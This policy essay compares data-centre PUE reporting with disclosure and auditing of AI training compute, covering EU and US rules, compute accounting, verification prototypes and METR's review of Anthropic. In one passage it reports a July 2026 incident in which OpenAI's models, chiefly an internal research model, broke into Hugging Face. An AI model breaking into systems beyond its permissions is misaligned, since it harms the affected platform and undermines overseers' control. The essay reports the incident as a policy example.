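The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, objects in Peters (2026), *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, that the EU's data center rating scheme ignores differences in engineering and geography. People have long made the same complaint about comparing PUE in Sweden with PUE in Singapore, and it has some merit. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) says the scheme should make it easier to compare sites in the same region, but buyers may also compare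 a site rated B in Finland with one rated D in Spain.

The other criticism concerns renewable energy. Mereu, citing EUobserver, reports that operators could offset fossil fuel use with green certificates, as long as the certificates cover a year's total consumption. For example, a site might use 100 GWh a year, with 40 GWh coming from renewable sources at the time of use and 60 GWh from gas plants, mostly at night. If it bought certificates for enough solar power generated on summer afternoons, its REF would be 100%. If it had to match its use hourly, its REF would be 40%.

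A label based on the first figure would give readers little information about which power plants supplied the site. The EU database already separates certificates from on-site generation, so the Commission could show that breakdown beside the label without asking operators for more data. The same certificates could also weaken the minimum performance standards that the Commission is preparing.

### What AI developers have to disclose

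AI laws give the public even less than the EU database does. None of the main rules makes developers publish a training compute figure:

| Rule | What the government receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notification of models at 10^25 FLOP; compute, training time and energy use on request | A list of models with systemic risk; a summary of training content |
| California SB 53 | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Transparency reports and safety frameworks |
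| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Disclosure statements; incident reports | Documents similar to California's |
| US rule proposed in 2024, never adopted | Quarterly notices of training runs above 10^26 operations | No regular publication |

In the EU, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches 10^25 FLOP or the developer knows that it will. The notice must show that the model meets the threshold. Developers must also keep technical documentation that includes training compute, and give it to the AI Office on request. Officials who receive it must protect trade secrets.

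The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. A listed model was probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but not certainly, because the Commission can also designate models trained with less. Readers also couldn't tell from the list whether a model was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP or 10^27.

California lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A company that publishes a safety framework because the law requires it reveals that it has trained, or started training, at least one model above 10^26 operations, but not which model or how many.

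The US government came close to collecting much more. In 2023, Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters. In September 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring companies to report quarterly on training runs above 10^26 operations, including those they planned to start within six months. The rule would also have covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100 chips at their 16-bit speed. Companies would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions. The bureau had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

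Disclosure duties that start when a company releases a model can miss models it uses only internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may cover such models. The example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model it used only internally. In California, developers send their summaries of internal risks to the state, so the public would normally learn of such a model only if its developer chose to mention it or something went wrong.

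### What outsiders have to guess

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Outsiders need parameter counts and dataset sizes to estimate training compute from a model's architecture, and training time to estimate it from the hardware used.

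Missing figures also distort trends. In the same survey, reported parameter counts stayed near one trillion for three years, but the leading companies stopped reporting during that period. Models may have stopped growing, or the companies with the largest models may just have left the sample. Published PUEs were also skewed by missing data, but mostly from the worst performers.

Outsiders can still estimate a company's compute use from its spending or its chips. For 2025, Epoch AI used press reports that Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion and a loss of $5.2 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. The reports also gave training costs of $4.1 billion and a gross margin of 40%. From that margin, Epoch AI inferred that serving customers took the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion. A 50% margin would have lowered that figure to $2.25 billion. Counting chips is also difficult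 because, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), some developers mainly rent them, so a list of what they own would miss most of what they use.

An outsider can learn little about a single model even from accurate spending data. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic reported a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at half its peak speed, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $112 million, so half of Anthropic's bill would pay for about 40 such runs. An outsider who saw only the bill might easily have assumed that each new Claude model used far more than 10^26 operations.

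In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic said that most of its models that year were below 10^26 FLOP, and some were well below it. McCandlish added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, which could explain part of the error. If outsiders infer from a model's test scores that it took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, but its developer is three times as efficient as they assume, the true figure is about 6.7 × 10^25, and they would wrongly place the model above the American threshold.

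Anthropic's statement is useful but leaves a lot unclear. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, notes McCandlish's clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" means the largest models may have used more, and guesses which those were. A table with one line for each model would have made guessing unnecessary.

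Wrong estimates can also lead to bad policy. backslashN worries that several plans for international agreements assume that anyone training a dangerous model would need a cluster large enough for inspectors to monitor. If frontier models need less compute than the planners thought, smaller clusters become a concern sooner. On domestic law, McCandlish similarly says that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some capable models if used on its own. Legislators in California and New York chose that number without knowing how much compute the leading companies were using.

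### How Anthropic divides its compute

In September 2026, Anthropic published a different kind of compute figure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute among different kinds of work, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. The company said it wanted to "minimize the gap between what frontier labs know and what the public knows" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

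EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that from July 13 to 20, safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and AI-driven research took about 12%. These percentages describe a whole company, unlike training compute, which describes one model. A regulator could use such percentages to see whether a developer was putting more resources into safety or handing more of its research to AI agents.

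Both percentages are ratios, so they have some of PUE's weaknesses. One week may be as unrepresentative as a PUE reading from one cold night, especially if a large training run starts or stops during it. The percentages also depend on what counts as safety work and on the total the company divides by.

An imaginary company shows how much this can matter. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which 64% of compute goes to research on making models more capable, 4% to other research, such as safety, and 4% to classifiers that watch for misuse. The rest serves customers or stands idle. The company could report any of these as its safety share:

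| What it counts as safety work | What it divides by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | All compute | 4% |
| Safety research | All research | 6% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | All research plus the classifiers | 11% |

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish such breakdowns regularly and have an independent auditor verify them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the detailed version of the proposal, would have each company log every job in a database, with its chip-hours, chip type, model and purpose. The public would see only the shares. This division is sensible because the log could reveal details of unreleased models, while the shares would reveal little about any one of them. The shares would still need common definitions, or each company would choose the row of the table that makes it look best.

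### What secrecy protects

Developers usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, because a rival can use the architecture-based formula to work out how much data a model was trained on. Suppose a rival guesses from a model's speed and price that it has 200 billion parameters. If the developer publishes a training figure of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, the rival can divide it by six times the number of parameters to get 7 trillion tokens. If the developer publishes only that the figure is between 3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, the rival can only narrow the number of tokens to between 2.5 trillion and 8.3 trillion.

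The division of compute between stages of development is more sensitive than the total. A rival that learned how much compute went into reinforcement learning or generating practice problems for a successful model could copy the allocation without paying for the experiments that led to it. Publishing this detail could also speed up AI development generally, even though the reporting rule is meant to improve safety. Disclosing the number and location of chips could help someone sabotage a data center or steal a model.

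These arguments don't justify hiding everything. Knowing that a model's compute totaled 10^25 FLOP wouldn't help a thief find its weights. McCandlish accepted that publishing Anthropic's information would weaken the company's competitive position somewhat, but thought the issue had become too important for the company to stay silent.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. If a developer published a figure that was ten times too low, a chip supplier, a former employee or a researcher with a good estimate might notice. If only one government office sees the figure, that office needs the staff and expertise to find the mistake itself.

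Giving different readers different levels of access can help, but the public sees less of the evidence. METR saw more than it could publish when it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

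METR could still share its main conclusions, say whether they depended on redacted material, and list important evidence it could not discuss. This is much better than leaving a gap unexplained. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside experts who might have interpreted it differently could not see it.

### A tiered design

A compute reporting standard should give the regulator the full report and decide item by item what the public sees. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends something similar for its own metrics, some of which it would share only with governments or auditors. For the specimen model, the division could look like this:

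| Item | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, likely range 0.99–1.09 | Between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25, with a note that the likely range crosses the EU threshold |
| Compute by activity | Full breakdown | Full breakdown three years after release |
| Excluded items | Amount for each | Names of the items; amounts three years after release |
| Chips, running time and utilization | Full records | Not published |
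| Rules, method, and whether planned or measured | Full | Full |
| Planned figure | Before the main training run | Whether the final total exceeded the plan |
| Anything withheld | Full version | A description of what is missing and why |

The public bands should have edges at the legal thresholds, so that readers can see which duties apply. Bands about a factor of three wide would separate 10^25 from 10^26 without allowing much reverse engineering. They would also discourage boasting. Data center operators competed to lower PUE by hundredths. A developer can't gain much by advertising a low compute figure, but it might advertise a high one as a sign of a powerful model.

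The EU's documentation form for general-purpose models already takes a similar approach to model size. Developers report the number of parameters to two significant figures for the AI Office, and as a broad range that they can share more widely.

The EU uses aggregates for data centers, but they are less suitable for frontier AI. An average over hundreds of sites reveals almost nothing about any one of them, whereas Epoch AI's survey of the largest users of AI chips covers only five developers. If a regulator published the combined training compute of two companies, each could subtract its own figure to learn the other's. With five companies, each could still learn the total for its four main rivals. A regulator should publish aggregates only for larger groups, such as all models above 10^23 FLOP, and publish bands for individual frontier models.

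The three-year delay is a compromise: training methods change quickly, so an old breakdown would be worth much less to a competitor, but researchers could still use it to test their estimates, and legislators could see whether past thresholds had covered the right models. Without a fixed date, companies would have little reason ever to say a figure was safe to publish. A developer that wanted a longer delay could ask for one and explain why.

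Models that a company uses only internally need an entry too. The regulator should receive the same report on them as on released models. The public could see how many such models each company has in each band, without their names or purposes. If a company reported no internal models above 10^25 FLOP and such a model later caused an incident, the public could hold the company to that specific statement.

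## Checking whether reports are true

A regulator that receives a full compute report still has to decide whether to believe it. The developer writes the report, keeps the logs behind it and may benefit from reporting a low figure. Data center operators were in a similar position with PUE, except that one of the two numbers used to calculate it, total facility energy, also appeared on an electricity bill.

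### How outsiders checked PUE

The Green Grid defined three levels of PUE claim. An operator with a "reported" PUE published the figure with the details the rules required. An operator with a "registered" PUE also gave the Green Grid the data behind the figure. A "certified" PUE needed an independent check. At the first two levels, nobody except the operator had to examine the meters, so an operator could report or register a wrong PUE if its paperwork was consistent.

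Government schemes had stricter checks. To get EPA's Energy Star label, a data center needed a licensed engineer or architect to visit the site and sign the application. In Australia's NABERS, a public rating scheme for buildings that has covered data centers since 2013, accredited assessors collect 12 months of energy data and submit the rating to the scheme's administrator, which audits some of the ratings. An assessor can usually accept the utility's meter readings but needs evidence that the operator's own meters are accurate.

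Germany's 2023 law, as first passed, required larger data centers to have an outside body certify or validate their energy management systems. Such a certificate shows that an operator regularly measures its energy use and tries to reduce it, but doesn't confirm that a reported figure, such as a PUE of 1.3 for the past year, is correct.

The electricity bill is useful evidence because the utility produces it for its own purposes and loses money if the total is too low. But PUE is total energy divided by IT energy, and the bill shows only the total. For a site that takes in 12 MWh a day, an auditor can check the operator's annual total against bills for about 4,380 MWh. The figure for IT energy, say 3,650 MWh, comes from meters inside the building. If the operator overstated it by 5%, the site's reported PUE would fall from 1.20 to 1.14, and the bills would still match the reported total.

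Where customers rent space and pay for the power they use, their bills also give some evidence of IT energy. If a landlord overstated IT energy to improve its PUE, its reported figure would be higher than the amount of electricity its customers had paid for.

### Wrong readings and favorable choices

An auditor with a portable meter can find many ordinary mistakes. Suppose a site draws 1,400 kW and its servers use 1,000 kW, measured by four meters that should each show 250 kW. If one meter is set to the wrong scale and shows 500 kW, the operator will report a PUE of 1.12 instead of 1.40. An auditor can also check that both energy totals cover the same 12 months and that the operator has included the diesel for its generators.

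An audit does much less to prevent a choice that the rules allow. An auditor could approve either figure from the site that reported 1.40 with its meter at the UPS and 1.46 with its meter at the servers. The auditor checks whether the operator followed its stated method, and the standard includes both methods.

Compute reports have the same problem. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that technical ambiguities in how to count compute create loopholes that can make regulation less effective. An auditor could confirm every number in a developer's report even if the developer had left out 2 × 10^24 FLOP by treating synthetic data as public. Auditing can't fix an unclear definition, but an auditor can show how much each counting choice changed the result.

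### Who else has records of a training run

No outside company sends a developer a bill for the number of operations it performed. Several kinds of record come close:

| Record | Who holds it | What it shows | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud bills | The cloud provider | The type of chip and the hours rented | Idle time, other jobs, unknown utilization |
| Chip purchases | The chip maker or seller | How many chips a company could have used | Rented, resold or uninstalled chips |
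| Site power | The utility | How much energy the whole site used, and when | Cooling, other equipment, other jobs |
| Job logs | The developer | Which job ran on which chips, for which model | Missing or mislabeled jobs |

If the developer that trained on 6,000 H100 chips for 50 days rented them, the cloud provider's bill would show 7.2 million chip-hours. At 30–50% utilization, that is between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.28 × 10^25 operations. The bill would therefore show that the run was near the EU's 10^25 threshold, but not whether it exceeded it.

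Cloud providers are also less independent than electric utilities. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so each has an interest in a customer's success. Google trains its own models on its own chips, so those runs may have no outside bill.

Purchase records are better for ruling companies out. A company with access to 6,000 H100s and no other chips could perform about 9.4 × 10^25 operations in a year at 50% utilization. It could pass the EU threshold in 39 days but would need more than a year to reach the American threshold of 10^26. If a regulator was sure that the company wasn't renting more chips elsewhere, it could stop worrying about the American threshold for this company for a while.

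Power records can show when a site was busy. A long, steady draw suggests training, while the power used to serve customers tends to rise and fall with demand. But a site running many jobs at once can also have a steady draw, and the utility cannot tell which model the electricity was for.

Only the job logs show which chips were used for a particular model, and the developer keeps them. The other records can be used to check whether the logs are complete. If the developer's logs add up to 6.4 million chip-hours and the cloud bill lists 7.2 million, 0.8 million are missing from the logs. At 45% utilization, those hours would amount to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to take a model reported at 9 × 10^24 over the EU threshold. The missing hours may have been idle time or unrelated experiments, but the developer would have to show that.

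### Estimating the maximum compute from site energy

Site energy can also give a rough upper bound on the operations a data center performed. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and has a 16-bit peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Dividing speed by power gives about 1.41 × 10^12 operations per joule. One MWh is 3.6 × 10^9 joules, so:

Maximum operations per MWh ≈ 1.41 × 10^12 × 3.6 × 10^9 ≈ 5.1 × 10^21

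Suppose the utility's records show that the site with the 6,000 chips used 10,000 MWh during the 50 days. Each further assumption brings the estimate down:

| Assumption | Training compute |
|---|---|
| All the electricity goes to chips running at peak speed | 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The site has a PUE of 1.2 | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Chips use 60% of the IT energy, and the rest goes to other parts | 2.5 × 10^25 |
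| The chips achieve 45% of their peak speed | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The first row gives the safest upper bound because it depends least on what the operator says. But a developer using 8-bit numbers could perform twice as many operations, which would raise the bound to about 1.0 × 10^26. Chips can also do more work per joule when they run below their maximum power, so a regulator should set the bound somewhat higher.

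The second row uses PUE for a purpose its designers never planned. If a faulty meter had led the operator to report 1.12 when the true figure was 1.40, the estimate of energy reaching the IT equipment would be 25% too high. A regulator that wants to check compute this way has a reason to care whether PUE is accurate.

This check can expose an impossible claim or a very large omission. If the developer reported 2 × 10^24 FLOP for the only job at the site, the third row would imply a utilization of about 8%, and a regulator should ask what the chips were doing. A report of 8 × 10^24 would imply a believable 31%, but energy records alone couldn't show whether the true figure was 8 × 10^24 or 1.1 × 10^25.

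### Accounting for every chip

Checking a declared training run doesn't reveal runs that the developer didn't declare. To detect those, researchers have proposed compute accounting, in which a company shows what all its chips were doing and an inspector works out whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a large training run.

The more chips a company has, the larger the share of its chip-hours it has to explain. A data center with 6,000 H100s has about 52.6 million chip-hours a year. If verified jobs account for 90%, the remaining 10% could provide about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilization, just under the EU threshold. A company with 60,000 chips would have to explain 99% of its chip-hours to give the same assurance. The companies with the largest models also tend to have the most chips, so they would need the most complete records.

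*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how sensors outside the chips could estimate total use, for example by counting the hours each chip was active. Inspectors would also rerun parts of the declared jobs to confirm that the company had described them accurately, and would have to prevent tampering with the sensors. Even then, the method covers only the clusters that inspectors know about.

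Another proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), would build the measuring equipment into the chips. The chips would produce receipts for their work that an inspector could check without seeing the model or the data. A developer could use the receipts to show that no job contributed to a run above a threshold, and that the FLOP in all the receipts added up to the capacity of its data centers. Someone would first have to build this equipment and install it in enough chips.

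An honest report of training compute can differ from what an inspector measures, because the definition may exclude some of the operations the chips perform. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which rates the feasibility of compute accounting as medium, gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP in which the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10^25 because they recomputed results to save memory. The European Commission excludes recomputation, so a developer could honestly report the lower figure while an inspector found the higher one. Recomputing every activation once, the usual explanation for such a gap, adds only about a third, which is less than the gap in this example. An inspector should therefore ask for the recomputation settings and calculate how much extra work they would cause.

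### Dean and Larsen's audit of whole companies

In November 2026, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen proposed combining published breakdowns of compute with an audit of all of a company's computing. The audit would matter most if governments or the companies themselves limited the share that goes to making AI more capable. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* had earlier proposed such compute allocation requirements.

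The audit would start from the company's database of every job. Entries for research jobs would identify the owner, the code, the datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents the job had started. Entries for customer requests would list the account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the company later used the material for training. Transcripts would also be available, unless the company had agreed with the customer not to keep them.

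Next, the company converts its different chips to a common unit, such as equivalent hours on an H100. AI systems and people then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. Larsen and Dean count research that improves both safety and capabilities as capabilities work, so a company couldn't move a project into the safety category just by pointing to a safety benefit. They admit they don't have a crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. The company also estimates how much of its hardware was idle because it was broken, held as a spare or not yet in use.

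In full, the public summary in their example looks like this:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research on making models more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers, with the results not used in training | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The company could publish a summary every two weeks. It would include the method, the conversion rates between chips, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities work, chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

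This sampling would work well for big misclassifications. If one project used 10% of the compute in the sampled category, 30 draws would have about a 96% chance of selecting it at least once. For a project with 2% of that compute, the chance falls to about 45%. Even when a misclassified project is selected, a reader still has to recognize from the description that the company put it in the wrong category.

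An outside auditor would check the whole disclosure. Larsen and Dean think their basic method isn't strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies much more reason to evade it. Their main concerns include computing done outside the audited company and research the company misclassifies. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat, but nobody has yet used such a system at full scale.

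With an error of 6%, a regulator could still distinguish a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities from one that spends 20%, but the error would be much too large for checking one model against a threshold. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and 6% of that is $534 million, enough to pay for nearly five runs of 10^26 operations at the earlier estimate of $112 million each. To check a single model, a regulator would need the detailed entries for that model as well as the company-wide audit.

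Larsen and Dean also want companies to publish through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California requires and later moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated law. Senior managers would then have a personal reason to check the numbers before signing them, which could uncover mistakes.

### What researchers have built so far

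Some researchers are trying to verify the training itself, with less need to trust the developer's records. *OVIG* (2026) sets out a way to do this by repeating small parts of a run:

1. The developer and the checkers agree on the training task, including the order in which the model will see the data.
2. The developer trains the model and saves its exact state at regular intervals.
3. The developer publishes a short code calculated from all the saved states. Changing any of them afterwards would change the code.
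4. The checkers choose some intervals, start from the saved state at the beginning of each and repeat the training steps.
5. They compare the result with the next saved state.

The developer has to commit to the saved states before it learns which intervals the checkers will choose. Suppose a run has 100 intervals and the developer has faked 10 of them. Repeating 20 intervals chosen at random would find at least one fake about 90% of the time. But for a run of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, repeating a fifth of the work would take about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost more than most regulators could afford.

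*OVIG* also requires the training task to be public. Leading developers keep theirs secret, so they would need to let checkers repeat the steps inside a secure facility. A successful check would show that the developer had carried out the run it declared, but the developer could still have carried out others that it didn't declare.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working prototype that produces a signed record of training. A developer sends the model, data and settings to a platform, which runs the job and records a code computed from each file's contents. Anyone can later use these codes to check whether a file has changed. So far, the prototype handles only fairly simple tasks on tables and images, which are far from training a language model across thousands of chips. It also covers only the jobs that developers send to the platform.

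Cryptographers have made more progress with finished models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that it produced a given response. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The proofs could also let a customer check that the model answering a question is the one described in a compute report.

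FlashProve doesn't prove how a model was trained, and its overhead is 70–95 times, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). If proving training had a similar overhead, proving one run of 10^25 FLOP would take as much computing as 70–95 such runs. For now, regulators will have to rely mainly on logs, bills and people who can ask questions.

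### The EU AI Office

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026, which Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) described as making Brussels the world's top AI regulator. These powers come from four articles of the AI Act, listed by 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report:

- Article 91 lets it request documents and information.
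- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand access for that purpose.
- Article 93 lets it order a company to correct a problem.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can also face a fine just for refusing a request for information (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

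For checking training compute, the power to request information is the most useful. The office could ask a developer for its job logs, its cloud bills and the assumptions behind its estimate. Evaluating the finished model would help much less, because the office can't tell from a model's answers how many operations went into training it. Evaluation could still raise suspicions if a model with a low reported figure performed far better than others of its size.

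The office has started to use these powers to check compliance. In its first requests for information, it asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their special duties, according to Mätzler. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. None of these steps is a published audit of a compute figure.

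The office has set up separate channels for complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on other companies' models, and reports from whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may be especially valuable for checking compute reports, because an engineer who helped run an unlogged training job could tell the office about it, and an auditor would struggle to find it in the remaining records.

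Its staff is small for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of enforcement.

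### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have recently gained access to records that regulators have not always asked for. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. The AI Office's 36 evaluators could carry out about 14 assessments of that size at once if they did nothing else.

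Anthropic gave METR training compute figures, broken down by type of work, and test scores for unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling the access unprecedented. But METR was studying how quickly AI was speeding up research, not auditing how much compute Anthropic used to train each model.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but said that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. The measured increase in Anthropic's capability index was 1.9 times, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An outsider who could see all the data might have settled on a different number within that range, but Anthropic redacted too much of METR's key evidence for outsiders to make that judgment.

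Access to the private records was still valuable because METR could compare them with Anthropic's public statements. In August, Anthropic had said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the company's private report gave a central estimate just below two, though the company also considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from numbers in that report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

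A figure of 1.97 is below 2, so an auditor who looked only for false statements would have had nothing to correct. METR was free to comment on the reasoning as well as the numbers, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Similarly, an operator who measures PUE at the UPS reports a correct number but has chosen the more flattering way to present it.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been more critical of a previous risk report, saying that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and, among other problems, relied on a staff survey with too small a sample.

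Another strength of the arrangement is the evaluators' independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its assessment, although it used Anthropic's models for free. Data center operators, by contrast, usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may worry about losing the next contract.

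But the company still controls who comes in. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the six employees equipment and workspace in its offices, and kept the right to require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A regulator can't assume that every developer will admit an evaluator voluntarily, especially if the developer has something to hide.

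### Showing how well someone has checked a figure

A compute reporting standard could use evidence levels like the Green Grid's, with a label beside every published figure:

| Label | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Stated | The developer gives the figure and explains its method |
| Recorded | The developer also gives the regulator its job logs, and the cloud provider or data center confirms the chip-hours |
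| Audited | An independent auditor reconciles those records, inspects the training code and repeats a sample of the calculations |

A "stated" figure would be enough for a developer whose highest plausible total is a tenth of the threshold. A developer just below a threshold should need an audit, since a small error could exempt it from its duties. The regulator should choose the auditor, even if the developer pays, and should also audit a few developers at random so that reporting a low figure doesn't rule out an audit.

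The auditor should calculate what the total would be under other plausible readings of the rules, because confirming the developer's version would miss a favorable choice. For the 200-billion-parameter model, the published statement might read:

> The records support a figure of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. Treating the synthetic data as public would reduce it to 8.4 × 10^24. Including reward models and steps repeated after crashes would raise it to 1.09 × 10^25.

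If the developer redacts part of the evidence, the auditor should be free to say so and to say whether its conclusion depends on the redacted part, as METR did. The auditor should send the unredacted version directly to the regulator. Otherwise, the regulator could know less about the model than the auditor does, even though the regulator has to enforce the rule.

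## Setting limits and keeping them up to date

Accurate reporting matters most when a law limits the reported number. Data center operators had been trying to lower their PUE for years before Germany capped it by law, so their record shows how much voluntary targets achieved. In a 2014 Uptime Institute survey, about half of operators wanted a PUE between 1.2 and 1.5, and another 12% were aiming for 1.0 to 1.2, according to Data Center Knowledge. A further 2% wanted less than 1.0, which the global task force's rules did not allow.

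### Average PUE since 2007

The survey averages, as Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, report them, are:

| Year | Average PUE |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 2.50 |
| 2011 | 1.98 |
| 2014 | 1.65 |
| 2018 | 1.58 |
| 2019 | 1.67 |
| 2020 | 1.59 |
| 2021 | 1.57 |
| 2022 | 1.55 |
| 2023 | 1.58 |
| 2024 | 1.56 |
| 2025 | 1.54 |
| 2026 | 1.52 |

Overhead fell by more than half between 2007 and 2014, from 150% of IT energy to 65%. Over the next twelve years it fell by only a fifth, to 52%.

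The early figures are less certain than the table suggests. In 2014, Data Center Knowledge gave Uptime's average for 2011 as 1.89 rather than 1.98, and Utility Dive later gave it as 1.8. Data Center Knowledge also reported a slight rise from 1.67 in 2013 to 1.7 in 2014, and quoted Uptime's Matt Stansberry: "We're not really getting anywhere." Every version shows a steep fall and then slow progress, but a year-to-year change of 0.02 may not reflect a real change in efficiency.

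### Why progress slowed

The simplest explanation is that operators ran out of cheap improvements. Donnellan and colleagues say that in the early years operators discovered how inefficient their sites were and found many easy fixes. Operators let the supply air get warmer, put barriers between hot and cold aisles, covered empty rack slots and improved the cooling controls. Further savings usually required new equipment, and installing it could mean shutting down servers that customers were using.

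*Data center PUEs flat since 2013* (Lawrence, 2020) gives the same explanation and notes that Google's figures follow almost the same curve at much lower values. This is good evidence because Google reports on its own sites, so its figures don't depend on who answers a survey. PUE also can't go below 1.0, so Google's fleet average of 1.09 can fall by at most 0.09.

Old data centers also keep the average high. In 2026, 27% of respondents worked in data centers more than 15 years old. New sites routinely achieve 1.3 or better where the climate helps, but operators keep the old ones running because demand is high and new equipment is expensive and slow to arrive.

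But the average also counts every site equally, which hides much of the improvement. Suppose nine sites with 1 MW of IT load each have a PUE of 1.6, and one site with 21 MW has a PUE of 1.2. The average per site is 1.56, but the ten sites together have a PUE of 1.32. Uptime has published both kinds of average for two years:

| Year | Average per site | Weighted by capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.58 | 1.47 |
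| 2026 | 1.52 | 1.36 |

*Large data centers are mostly more efficient, analysis confirms* (Davis, 2024) gives the weighted figure for 2023, and Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives the one for 2026. Between those years, overhead fell by 10% on the unweighted measure and by 23% on the weighted one. The plateau therefore describes a typical building much better than a typical unit of computing power.

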